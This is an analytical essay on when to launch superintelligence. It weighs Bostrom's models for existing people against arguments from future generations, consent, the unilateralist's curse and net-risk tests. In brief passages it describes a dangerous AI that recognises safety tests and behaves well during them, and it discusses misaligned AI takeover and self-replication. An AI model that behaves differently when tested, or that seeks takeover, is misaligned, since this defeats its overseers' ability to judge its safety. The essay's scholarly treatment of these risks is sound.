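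Estimates of the danger from AI range from a few per cent to 50 per cent, so it helps to see how the two dates change with the starting risk. The other figures are as before.

| AI risk today | Wait that gives humanity the best chance | Wait that maximises living people's lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | None |
| 20% | 30 years | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 39 years | 9.5 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% should want to wait under either view. Below about 20%, the two views lead to opposite conclusions about waiting. A compromise is possible, because if the risk starts at 20%, waiting ten years would cut it to 7% and shorten living people's expected lifespan by about 9%.

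### Discounting and the value of extra years

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted for as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom's medium rate is 3% a year, on top of the chance of being dead by then. A life with death rate *m* is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) discounted years, so 1,400 years shrink to 33, while the 40 years that people have now shrink to 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now or never from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people value the later years of a very long life as much as the early ones.

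In the timing model, discounting lengthens the recommended wait in the standard case from a few months to about two and a half years. But it can shorten the wait if life after a safe launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement to begin sooner. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, the best choice in Bostrom's table is to launch immediately if the starting risk is 20% and to wait 6.7 years if it is 50%.

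Better living conditions cannot justify every hasty launch, though. When the AI risk is falling by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the acceptable launch risk never exceeds about 35%, however good the future might be. Above that level, a short delay makes people more likely to reach that future, so valuing it more strengthens the case for waiting. The limit applies only if the delay reduces the risk.

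People may also value their first extra decades more than later ones. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their expected lifespan unchanged. Bostrom models this reluctance by making the value of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years proportional to *x*^(1 − γ). When γ is zero, twice as much life is worth twice as much. He takes his medium value of γ, 0.26, from surveys in health economics. At that value, twice as much life is worth about 1.67 times as much.

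This lengthens the wait, but less than one might expect. With this value, a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, Bostrom gets a wait of 1.1 years from a starting risk of 20% and 8.4 years from 50%, if safety improves by 10% a year. The risk at launch is still between 18% and 21%. A cautious person in this model therefore accepts about the same chance of death as in Russian roulette, the comparison that Bostrom rejects. The surveys asked about lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value a ninth century of life.

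Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A version of Jones's problem with round numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs, and can be switched off to end the danger while preserving the gains. The planner should stop once people would give up ten years' worth of extra consumption for one more year of life, because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk. Suppose they would give up six years' worth at the start. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises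 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

Jones also found that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life are the same good that extinction would destroy. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and had no effect on incomes, a person who valued all years equally would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%, however little they cared about getting richer. For rich societies, the case for accepting high risks from AI therefore depends mostly on medical gains, because wealth alone is a weak reason.

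### Moving quickly and then pausing

Bostrom then drops two assumptions of the models above, that anyone could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. In his first phase, nobody has yet built AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so safety researchers must study weaker systems and guess how their results will carry over. In his second phase, a company has AGI but has not yet deployed it widely. Its researchers can now examine the real system, look for ways it fails, and use it to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress on safety, followed by diminishing returns.

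In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 16 months remove nearly half the risk. At the 5% rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left, so the early part of a pause is much more valuable than the rest. If AGI were available now and the starting risk were 20%, the best pause would last 1.3 years.

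Bostrom also considers a planner who could bring AGI forward. His advice is to get AGI quickly and then pause before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a risk of 20%. On the ordinary schedule, the planner would pause for about nine months after AGI arrived and launch at a risk of about 9%. If AGI were available immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 10%. The superintelligence would then arrive four and a half years sooner at almost the same risk.

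Following only half of that advice is unsafe. If a company hurries to AGI and competition then prevents it from pausing, it launches with the full 20% risk, about twice the risk of either plan. The model also assumes that the only harm from hurrying is losing some years of safety research. In practice, a rush might also mean less careful engineering and more rivals close behind, which would raise the starting risk and shorten the pause.

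Each month of a late pause would prolong exposure to systems just short of AGI, which might help people make biological weapons or destabilise relations between states. If the death rate doubled when AGI became available, the best pause in the 1.3-year case would shrink to between six and seven months.

All these calculations use a date chosen in advance, although the people in charge will learn more as they go. To model this learning, Bostrom assumes nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk *r* fails the test with probability *r*. Dangerous systems therefore usually fail repeatedly, but the tests barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

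Even a test this crude is very informative at first. By Bayes' rule, running one immediately would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best policy then bases the launch date on the results so far. If AGI is available now and progress later slows to 5% a year, Bostrom finds that launch under this policy comes after an average of 1.4 years for a system whose risk was 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose risk was 99%.

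Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait compared with launching on the best fixed date. In the case just given, it adds about a year and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety progress after the first burst is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait by two years and raises the launch risk by 1.5 percentage points. Testing is better in both cases by the model's measure of well-being, but it does not always make a launch safer.

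Testing brings these benefits only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans when a test goes badly, as Bostrom says. The test must also measure what it is meant to measure. If a dangerous system can recognise tests and behave well during them, it will pass much more often than in the model, and a series of passes will give its developers false confidence.

### Objections to the inputs

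#### Longer lives without AGI

The case for hurrying depends on people now alive dying at roughly the current rate unless superintelligence prevents it. If ordinary medicine or a narrower kind of AI slowed ageing first, they would lose less by waiting. In the standard case, cutting the death rate by 90% lengthens the best wait from under four months to about 24 years and lowers the acceptable launch risk from 19% to under 2%.

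Bostrom accepts the principle. In a similar example of his, people who become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years might prefer to launch in 50 years. Firmly expecting a treatment would make waiting less dangerous even before the treatment was available. He also calculates what would happen if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 when AGI arrived. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause stays at 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, but rises from 6.3 to 18 years for a starting risk of 80%. With a 1.5% discount rate, it rises to 5.1 years for the 20% risk and 33.8 years for the 80% risk.

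But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables give it no weight. This omission matters because the paper is about the interests of living people, many of whom are young enough to benefit from treatments that arrive in 30 years. He answers that longevity research has been slow, and that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. These points make a large fall in deaths unlikely within five years, but they are weaker evidence against one over the next three decades.

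Some critics would add brain preservation, which means preserving a dead person's brain in the hope that later technology can revive the mind. If everyone who died during the wait had a 50% chance of revival after a safe launch, the best wait in the standard case would be about seven years. Bostrom has said that existing techniques may well be good enough, but that hardly anyone has chosen to use them in several decades. So the argument may apply to the few people who have signed up, but it barely applies to the billions of others.

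#### Guessed rates of safety progress

Nobody has measured *s*, the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. There is no record of superintelligence launches from which to estimate it, and the assumption that it stays constant is mainly a convenience. Yet the recommended date depends on it in a surprising way. For a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's basic model gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait for living people |
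|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

If alignment research progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. If it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves little before most people now alive have died, so under the model it is best to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. On this view, despair about alignment research is a reason to build superintelligence immediately. Under Binder's rule, by contrast, humanity should wait about 170 years, given the same starting risk, a 1% rate of progress and a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

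Bostrom addresses this uncertainty by giving results for a wide range of rates, and most of the waits he calculates for living people last years, not centuries. That is useful, but a government still can't tell from the table which row applies to it. The rate also depends partly on choices. A pause in which governments pay for more safety research would have a higher *s* than one in which the best researchers lose access to advanced models and find other jobs.

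#### Outcomes other than death and success

In the basic model, either everyone dies or everyone gets a long life. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. It might also do something worse than kill people, such as enslave them permanently, which his calculation leaves out. If a failed launch were as bad for people as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the break-even risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 49%.

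### What could go wrong with a pause

No person or institution can choose when superintelligence arrives. Companies and governments want different things, and any attempt to delay it has side effects. Bostrom treats this as what economists call a problem of the second best, in which the ideal policy is out of reach and an imperfect version of it may be worse than none. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

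A campaign can do harm even if it fails. If governments ignore it and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. The campaign may also draw attention to AI's strategic value and so intensify competition between countries. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and attitudes may become too polarised for lawmakers to pass measured safety rules. AI companies and their allies may unite against the campaign, play down the danger, and sideline safety researchers.

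If a campaign succeeds, the government may still design the pause badly. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, which would make people less willing to accept another when it is needed. Poorly written rules can burden companies with paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the danger. If the rules exempt national security, work will move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight, a greater emphasis on weapons and perhaps weaker safety research. Some of the people who control the resulting systems might use them to seize power. Other developers may continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. Some members of an international agreement may be tempted to cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

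Even an effective pause could have bad side effects. It might cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have. It would prolong the danger from existing AI systems and from other threats that better AI might have helped to control. The authority that enforces it might become oppressive. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so AI could leap ahead when it ends, before society has adapted to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could build a superintelligence on a home computer, and no government could then control it.

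Finally, a temporary pause may become permanent. Bostrom adds a possible mechanism to those wolajacy and Grace debated. The people in charge usually won't be very old or very ill, so they will have less to lose from another delay than many other people do. When the launch date arrives, they may postpone the launch, and their successors may do the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

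Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong has no probabilities attached. He mentions that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research and better preparation for AGI, but he says little about how hurrying could go wrong. Hurrying could also militarise AI, provoke rivals or give a few people too much power. The list therefore gives planners reasons to design a pause carefully, but it cannot show that pausing is worse than continuing.

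A rough calculation shows how high the chance of backfiring can be before a pause stops being worthwhile. Suppose that a one-year pause removes two percentage points of AI risk if it works and adds ten if it backfires. With a starting risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the pause improves humanity's chances if the probability of backfiring is below about 16%. If the aim is instead to lengthen the lives of people alive today, the limit is below 1%, because ordinary deaths during the year cancel almost all of the gain. The dispute over pauses is therefore partly about politics, which these models don't cover, and a planner who counts only living people can accept only a much smaller risk of political mistakes.

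The risks also depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses its head start to make its system safer. This needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more of the dangers he lists, especially if it results from a popular movement against AI rather than a technical judgement. A worldwide ban with effective inspections could prevent the work from moving to armies or other countries, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent, because the research could not continue elsewhere.

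Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months, but several of his examples call for a pause of more than a year. The leading developer could therefore cover only part of such a pause alone, and rivals would have to agree to stop together for the rest. He suggests that if their projects were level, the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Such an agreement would avoid some of the dangers of an indefinite ban, but the two sides would have to make it before either was ready to launch.

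## Deciding whose interests count and who may take the risk

If the danger from AI starts at 20%, waiting about thirty years gives humanity its best chance of survival, but launching within months gives people now alive the longest expected lives. More calculation cannot settle whose interests should decide the date. Even if a company or government decides that question for itself, it may have no right to impose its choice on eight billion other people.

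### Future generations and people now alive

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the best-known argument for putting safety before speed, but it begins with a case for speed. It takes the standpoint of total utilitarianism, an impersonal view that ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so any delay in settling them wastes energy that could support lives. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay would then lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. On this view, hardly any charity could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second.

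But stars last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Suppose they could support life at a steady rate for one billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, and raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point would gain 1% of it. Bostrom concluded that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years, and that total utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk. (Some later writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom meant the loss from delay.)

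By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if, on net, it lowers existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom's argument implies that the length of a delay is almost irrelevant, but it doesn't show that delay is safe. If a pause removed half a percentage point of AI risk but exposed humanity to a full point of risk from engineered pandemics, a total utilitarian should oppose it.

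The answer also depends on whether we count lives that may never begin. Many people think nobody loses anything by not being born, so they see a duty to make people happy but none to make more happy people. On this person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people alive when it happens. Bostrom worked out the implications in 2003. If nobody alive could expect to benefit from very advanced technology, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster roughly comparable to poverty and disease. If some living people might benefit, they would have far more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would then have to balance safety against speed, which total utilitarians need not do.

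Living people don't all have the same interest in speed. In the earlier example, a launch has an 80% chance of being safe now and an 82% chance next year. An 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying during the year would have an 80% chance of reaching a safe launch if it came now, but only 74% if it came next year. A 25-year-old with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying would do better to wait. Bostrom finds that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, shortens the best wait further. Hurrying for the sake of "existing people" therefore exposes the young and healthy to a risk that mainly benefits the old and ill.

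The person-affecting view also gives little weight to humanity's survival. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived a long and happy life. If only the well-being of living people counts, little has gone wrong, yet most people would regard this as a catastrophe. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a calculation of healthy years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He thought concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's parents an earlier one. He also thinks that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible people equally. That is surely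 true, but governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, so ordinary politics already includes some concern for later generations.

### Whether AI successors could replace the value humanity would lose

Bostrom's case for safety assumes that nobody uses the stars after an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett challenged this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own and settle other stars. Total utilitarians care about conscious beings of any kind, so if the AIs were conscious and their lives went well, those lives would count as much as ours. Human extinction might not even count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's early definition, which covers any intelligent life from Earth.

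Barnett considers three outlooks: total utilitarianism, concern for people alive today, and attachment to the human species for its own sake. He thinks only the last clearly supports a long delay for alignment, and he finds that outlook uncompelling. He is therefore unsympathetic to a pause.

For total utilitarians, the case for delay can hold even if an AI civilisation would have some value. Let *v* be the value of a future run by misaligned AIs, as a fraction of the value of one run by humans. Preventing a takeover then saves 1 − *v* of the value of a human-run future. If *v* is 0.9, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point still gains 0.1% of that value, which is enough to justify a delay of a million years. The case for delay disappears only if *v* is extremely close to 1 or above it.

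A defender of Barnett can answer that nobody knows whether the figure is above or below 1. AI minds might be happier than ours, more numerous and perhaps kinder, or they might be none of these. If the evidence doesn't favor either possibility, a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer delay and can decide based on the more predictable benefits to living people.

There are some reasons, however, to put *v* below 1. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that the kind of beings who come to exist may matter much more than how many there are. He wants the future to reflect values he would endorse after careful thought, and he thinks other humans who reflect are more likely to reach similar values. He adds that the richest people already devote much of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. Another reason is that we know people are conscious but don't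 know whether AIs would be. If there is an even chance that they would not be, the expected *v* is half what it would be if they were certainly conscious. Delay also keeps a choice open, because humans could still create AI successors later if they came to think them better, but could not reverse their replacement once they were extinct.

Barnett shows that "everyone dies" and "all future value is lost" are different claims, and that Bostrom's figures support only the case against losing all future value. But someone who murders a family and moves a larger, happier family into their house has still done a terrible thing. Anyone who agrees has a reason to oppose a lethal takeover, even without favouring the human species or estimating *v*.

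### Causing deaths and allowing them

The murdered family also raises the question of whether causing a catastrophe is worse than allowing one of the same size. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. In her view, they may drive past one other person who will die without their help, but they may not drive over and kill a man trapped on the road, even though the number of deaths would be the same. James Rachels had argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Most people think the two men equally bad, but that may be because their motives are equally bad, so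 the comparison does not show that the difference never matters.

It can change the answer about AI. The world's 62 million deaths a year amount to 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths at once, and every death counted equally, a one-year delay would save more living people than it lost if it removed about 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. If one death caused were as bad as ten allowed, 0.08 points would be enough. (The 2.5% in Bostrom's timing model is higher because the model gives people of all ages the same death rate.)

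A company that decides not to build superintelligence lets people die of diseases the technology might have cured. It is harder to say whether a government that forbids the company to build it also lets those people die or actively harms them. Supporters of AI can argue that a ban harms millions, just as barring a surgeon from the operating theatre harms the patient. But an ordinary operation endangers only the patient. If the surgeon's method might blow up the hospital, stopping him protects everyone else in the building, and the patient has no right to be saved by putting them in that danger.

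The distinction between causing and allowing harm is a poor excuse for a government that leaves others to build the system. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has only allowed a death, but preventing it was her job, and protecting citizens from companies' dangerous projects is part of a government's job. The distinction counts most against whoever would launch the system. Even then, it does not settle whether they may launch, because launching creates a risk of death and not a certainty, and a rule against imposing any risk would forbid people to drive.

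### Consent to a shared risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts by asking readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that would kill everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, since for someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death amounts to an expected loss of nearly five months.

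Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman had a greater duty of restraint for three reasons. Nobody knows the odds that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, whereas the driver knows his odds. Altman might have been risking eight billion lives rather than four. And unlike Altman, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. OpenAI did release GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't justify the decision, just as a safe landing wouldn't justify the jump.

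The benefits differ too, as Häggström acknowledges, and the taxi analogy is less helpful here. Bostrom would say that the passengers are seriously ill and the hospital is on the other side of the bridge. A 1% risk might then be well worth taking. But if only one passenger is ill, the others can still object to the jump.

The first nuclear test, in 1945, was an earlier gamble on this scale. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The three who studied the problem found this very unlikely, and the test went ahead even though their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources. That report also called for more research, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

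Nobody can reduce risk to zero, so some level must be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström, who discusses this idea, gives no figure for himself but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. A limit therefore has to cover the whole course of development by every company. If each developer takes the full risk allowed, together they will exceed the limit.

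The obvious way to make a shared risk legitimate is to ask the people who bear it, as doctors must get a patient's informed consent before they operate. But Häggström accepts that this rule is hard to apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person has a veto, no such project can go ahead. If some people don't have one, they may bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this is no longer "informed consent". Häggström instead asks for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

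In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström applies this standard to Bostrom. He proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He rejects the paternalism of hurrying on people's behalf because a calculation shows that they would gain. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to disown his conclusions by saying he was only exploring the person-affecting view.

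The accusation of evasiveness is unfair, because Bostrom put "existing people" in his paper's title and had already said in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives more weight to speed. A reader in the online discussion of the paper made a better complaint, that some of its pithiest sentences, including the comparison with surgery, appear without any mention of that view. Häggström's point about consent is stronger still, and Bostrom's own comparison supports it, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent even if he is right that the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

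Bostrom's best answer is that waiting also imposes deaths on people who never consented. If superintelligence would have cured most diseases and governments delay it by ten years, hundreds of millions of people who would have preferred to take the gamble may die. They cannot take it on their own, as a patient can with a risky treatment, because the same launch endangers everybody. A rule that nobody may face death from a collective decision without agreeing to it would forbid both launching and waiting, so it fails in the same way as the strong precautionary principle.

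Häggström's side can reply that the people who die during a delay die of diseases no one gave them, and that needing a cure does not entitle them to risk other people's lives to find one. A majority can also reverse a decision to wait, but may never get the chance to reverse a launch. These are good reasons to require more agreement for a launch than for a delay, but a delay still needs some. Campaigners for a ban have no more authority than a company does to decide how many years the dying should wait, so they too need the backing of a legitimate public process. Häggström cites polls in which Western majorities favour slowing down, but pollsters seldom ask people to weigh ten years of lost cures against a stated risk, so such polls are weak evidence of informed consent to either course.

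Even a worldwide vote would exclude children and future generations, and a majority may have no right to impose a large risk of death on a minority that refuses it. Governments are also unlikely to hold such a vote soon. In the meantime, several developers may each be able to go ahead on their own judgement.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two rabbits on his estate, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in wild rabbits but did not, and it took only one person who misjudged the danger. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate that when each of many actors can take a step alone, the one who most overrates the step is likely to take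 it.

The curse resembles one that afflicts auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. It doesn't require anyone to be selfish or biased. Suppose that a step is in fact harmful, and that each of *N* actors judges it independently, with a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

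*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of error, the probability *P* that the group takes the harmful step is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The table also shows how much *P* changes if an actor has to persuade one other before going ahead.

| Number of actors | Chance of a harmful step if one can act alone | Chance if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
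| 20 | 64% | 26% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning, which may correct the most optimistic actor's mistake. But sharing can be slow and may not produce agreement, and the evidence may be too dangerous to spread.

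An actor who can't consult the others can still discount her own judgement. She should ask what the step is probably worth given that she is the only one who favours it, much as a careful bidder lowers his bid to allow for having been the most optimistic. In one example, the random error in each actor's estimate is as large as the variation in true value between projects. If two actors could take the step, each should go ahead only if it looks better than neutral by about half the typical size of the error. If four could, it should look better by the full size. Few people can make this calculation for a real decision.

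The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, while members keep their own opinions. People can obey existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The suspension held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. National laws help less with a worldwide risk, because the curse then applies between countries, and the most optimistic government is the one that gives permission.

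Holding a vote also requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take the step leaves out people who could have gained that ability but thought the step too dangerous to pursue. This is a serious problem for AI, because someone who decided years ago that nobody should build superintelligence probably doesn't run a company that can build it. A vote among frontier developers would therefore leave out many sceptics. The alternative is to give a vote to everyone the step would affect, which leads back to Häggström's demand for consent.

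Some critics think the principle would do more harm than good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, gives examples of people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It argues that social pressure already makes people too timid, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters may have benefited humanity overall, but reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. That benefit would not extend to a field in which deference is weak. Tubman and Petrov also did not gamble with everyone's survival in the hope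 of a benefit. Petrov refused to set off an irreversible step, and the principle would usually recommend the same restraint.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) better explains when the principle matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if rival chemists would not, because later trials can catch her mistakes. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless. The curse is dangerous where no later check exists, which Armstrong expects with rare but extreme disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He thought future AI would combine all three. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can therefore rely on its own judgement much more than one about to launch a superintelligence.

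The same mathematics applies when any single actor can block a good step. If ten actors each hold a veto, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the step harmful, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If every person on Earth had a veto over superintelligence, somebody would certainly use it, even if superintelligence were safe and would save billions of lives.

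Opponents of AI can point out that vetoes also obstruct pauses. If a voluntary pause works only when every leading developer joins, a single developer that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can block it. One developer can currently launch a system or prevent a pause on its own, so wrongly launching and wrongly refusing to pause both lead to more building.

A majority rule protects against both approving a harmful step and rejecting a good one. If six of ten independent actors must approve a step, and each has a 5% chance of error, the chance that they approve a harmful one is about three in a million. The chance that they reject a good one is about 64 in a million, because five errors are enough to block it. The real figures would be much worse, because AI developers are not independent. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and stand to profit from the same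 technology. If all ten would make the same mistake, a vote among them is no more reliable than one of them deciding alone. Some of the voters should therefore come from outside the industry.

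## Checking whether the new capability lowers total risk

People voting on a dangerous step need to know what they would gain from it. Its supporters usually promise a safety capability that would lower later risk by more than the risk of obtaining it. In the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan used the story of Camarina, an ancient city in Sicily, to show how such a bargain can go wrong. In Skeptic magazine's retelling, the Camarinans drained a marsh to improve public health, and enemies whom the marsh had kept away then wiped them out. Draining the marsh was a disaster for the city even if it fully succeeded against disease.

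### The net-risk test

A group should accept an initial risk only if surviving it and then living with the capability gives better odds than the baseline. Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe over some period without the capability, *c* the chance with it, and *x* the initial risk. The step is worth taking if

(1 − *x*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *b*,

so the most initial risk worth taking is 1 − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *c*).

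Suppose catastrophe is 15% likely this century without the capability and 5% likely with it. Taking the initial step lowers total risk only if the step's own chance of causing catastrophe is below 1 − 0.85/0.95, or about 10.5%. This limit is slightly higher than the ten-point difference because in some cases where the step causes a catastrophe, one would have happened later anyway.

Now suppose that the capability also brings a 6% risk that someone misuses it catastrophically. Humanity then has to survive the initial step, the remaining danger and the risk of misuse, so the capability lowers total risk only if (1 − *x*) × 0.95 × 0.94 is greater than 0.85. The limit on *x* falls to about 4.8%. If the risk of misuse were more than about 10.5%, the capability would not be worth having even if obtaining it were perfectly safe.

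The benefit also has to arrive in time. The table assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the century.

| What the capability does | Most initial risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Cuts later risk from 15% to 5% | 10.5% |
| The same, with a 6% risk of misuse | 4.8% |
| Protects people only in the second half of the century, with no misuse | 5.4% |
| Protects people only in the second half, with the full 6% risk of misuse | None |

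The last row describes a common situation. Researchers may publish a discovery that others can misuse immediately, while the vaccine or defence based on it takes decades.

A step can pass this test and still be a mistake if a safer route exists. Suppose the capability in the second row carries an initial risk of 3%. Humanity's chance of survival is then 86.6%, above the baseline of 85%. But if a slower method carried a 1% initial risk, left 10% of later risk and created nothing that could be misused, the chance would be 89.1%. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) traces this condition to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. Under the code, researchers may endanger life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method would provide them.

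Finally, any limits on misuse have to last as long as the capability does, because a government that promises never to misuse a technology can't make that promise for its successors.

### Asteroid deflection

An asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill over a billion people if it hit the Earth. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) puts the odds of discovering one on a collision course during the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000. Some weapons scientists wanted to prepare a defence in advance. The usual plan was to explode several nuclear devices near the asteroid, each nudging it a little further off course.

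Sagan and Ostro objected that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. This is harder, but they thought not by orders of magnitude. Of the hundred or so large asteroids then known to cross the Earth's orbit, only about one a century would come close enough to divert. But there were probably about 2,000 in all, and once astronomers had mapped nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and divert it.

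A 1 in 5,000 chance per century is 1 in 500,000 per year. Even a perfect defence would raise total risk if the yearly chance of someone using it to cause an equally large impact were higher than that. Sagan and Ostro thought it probably was much higher. They pointed out that in 1945 Hitler had ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive, so we can't assume that rulers would never harm their own countries.

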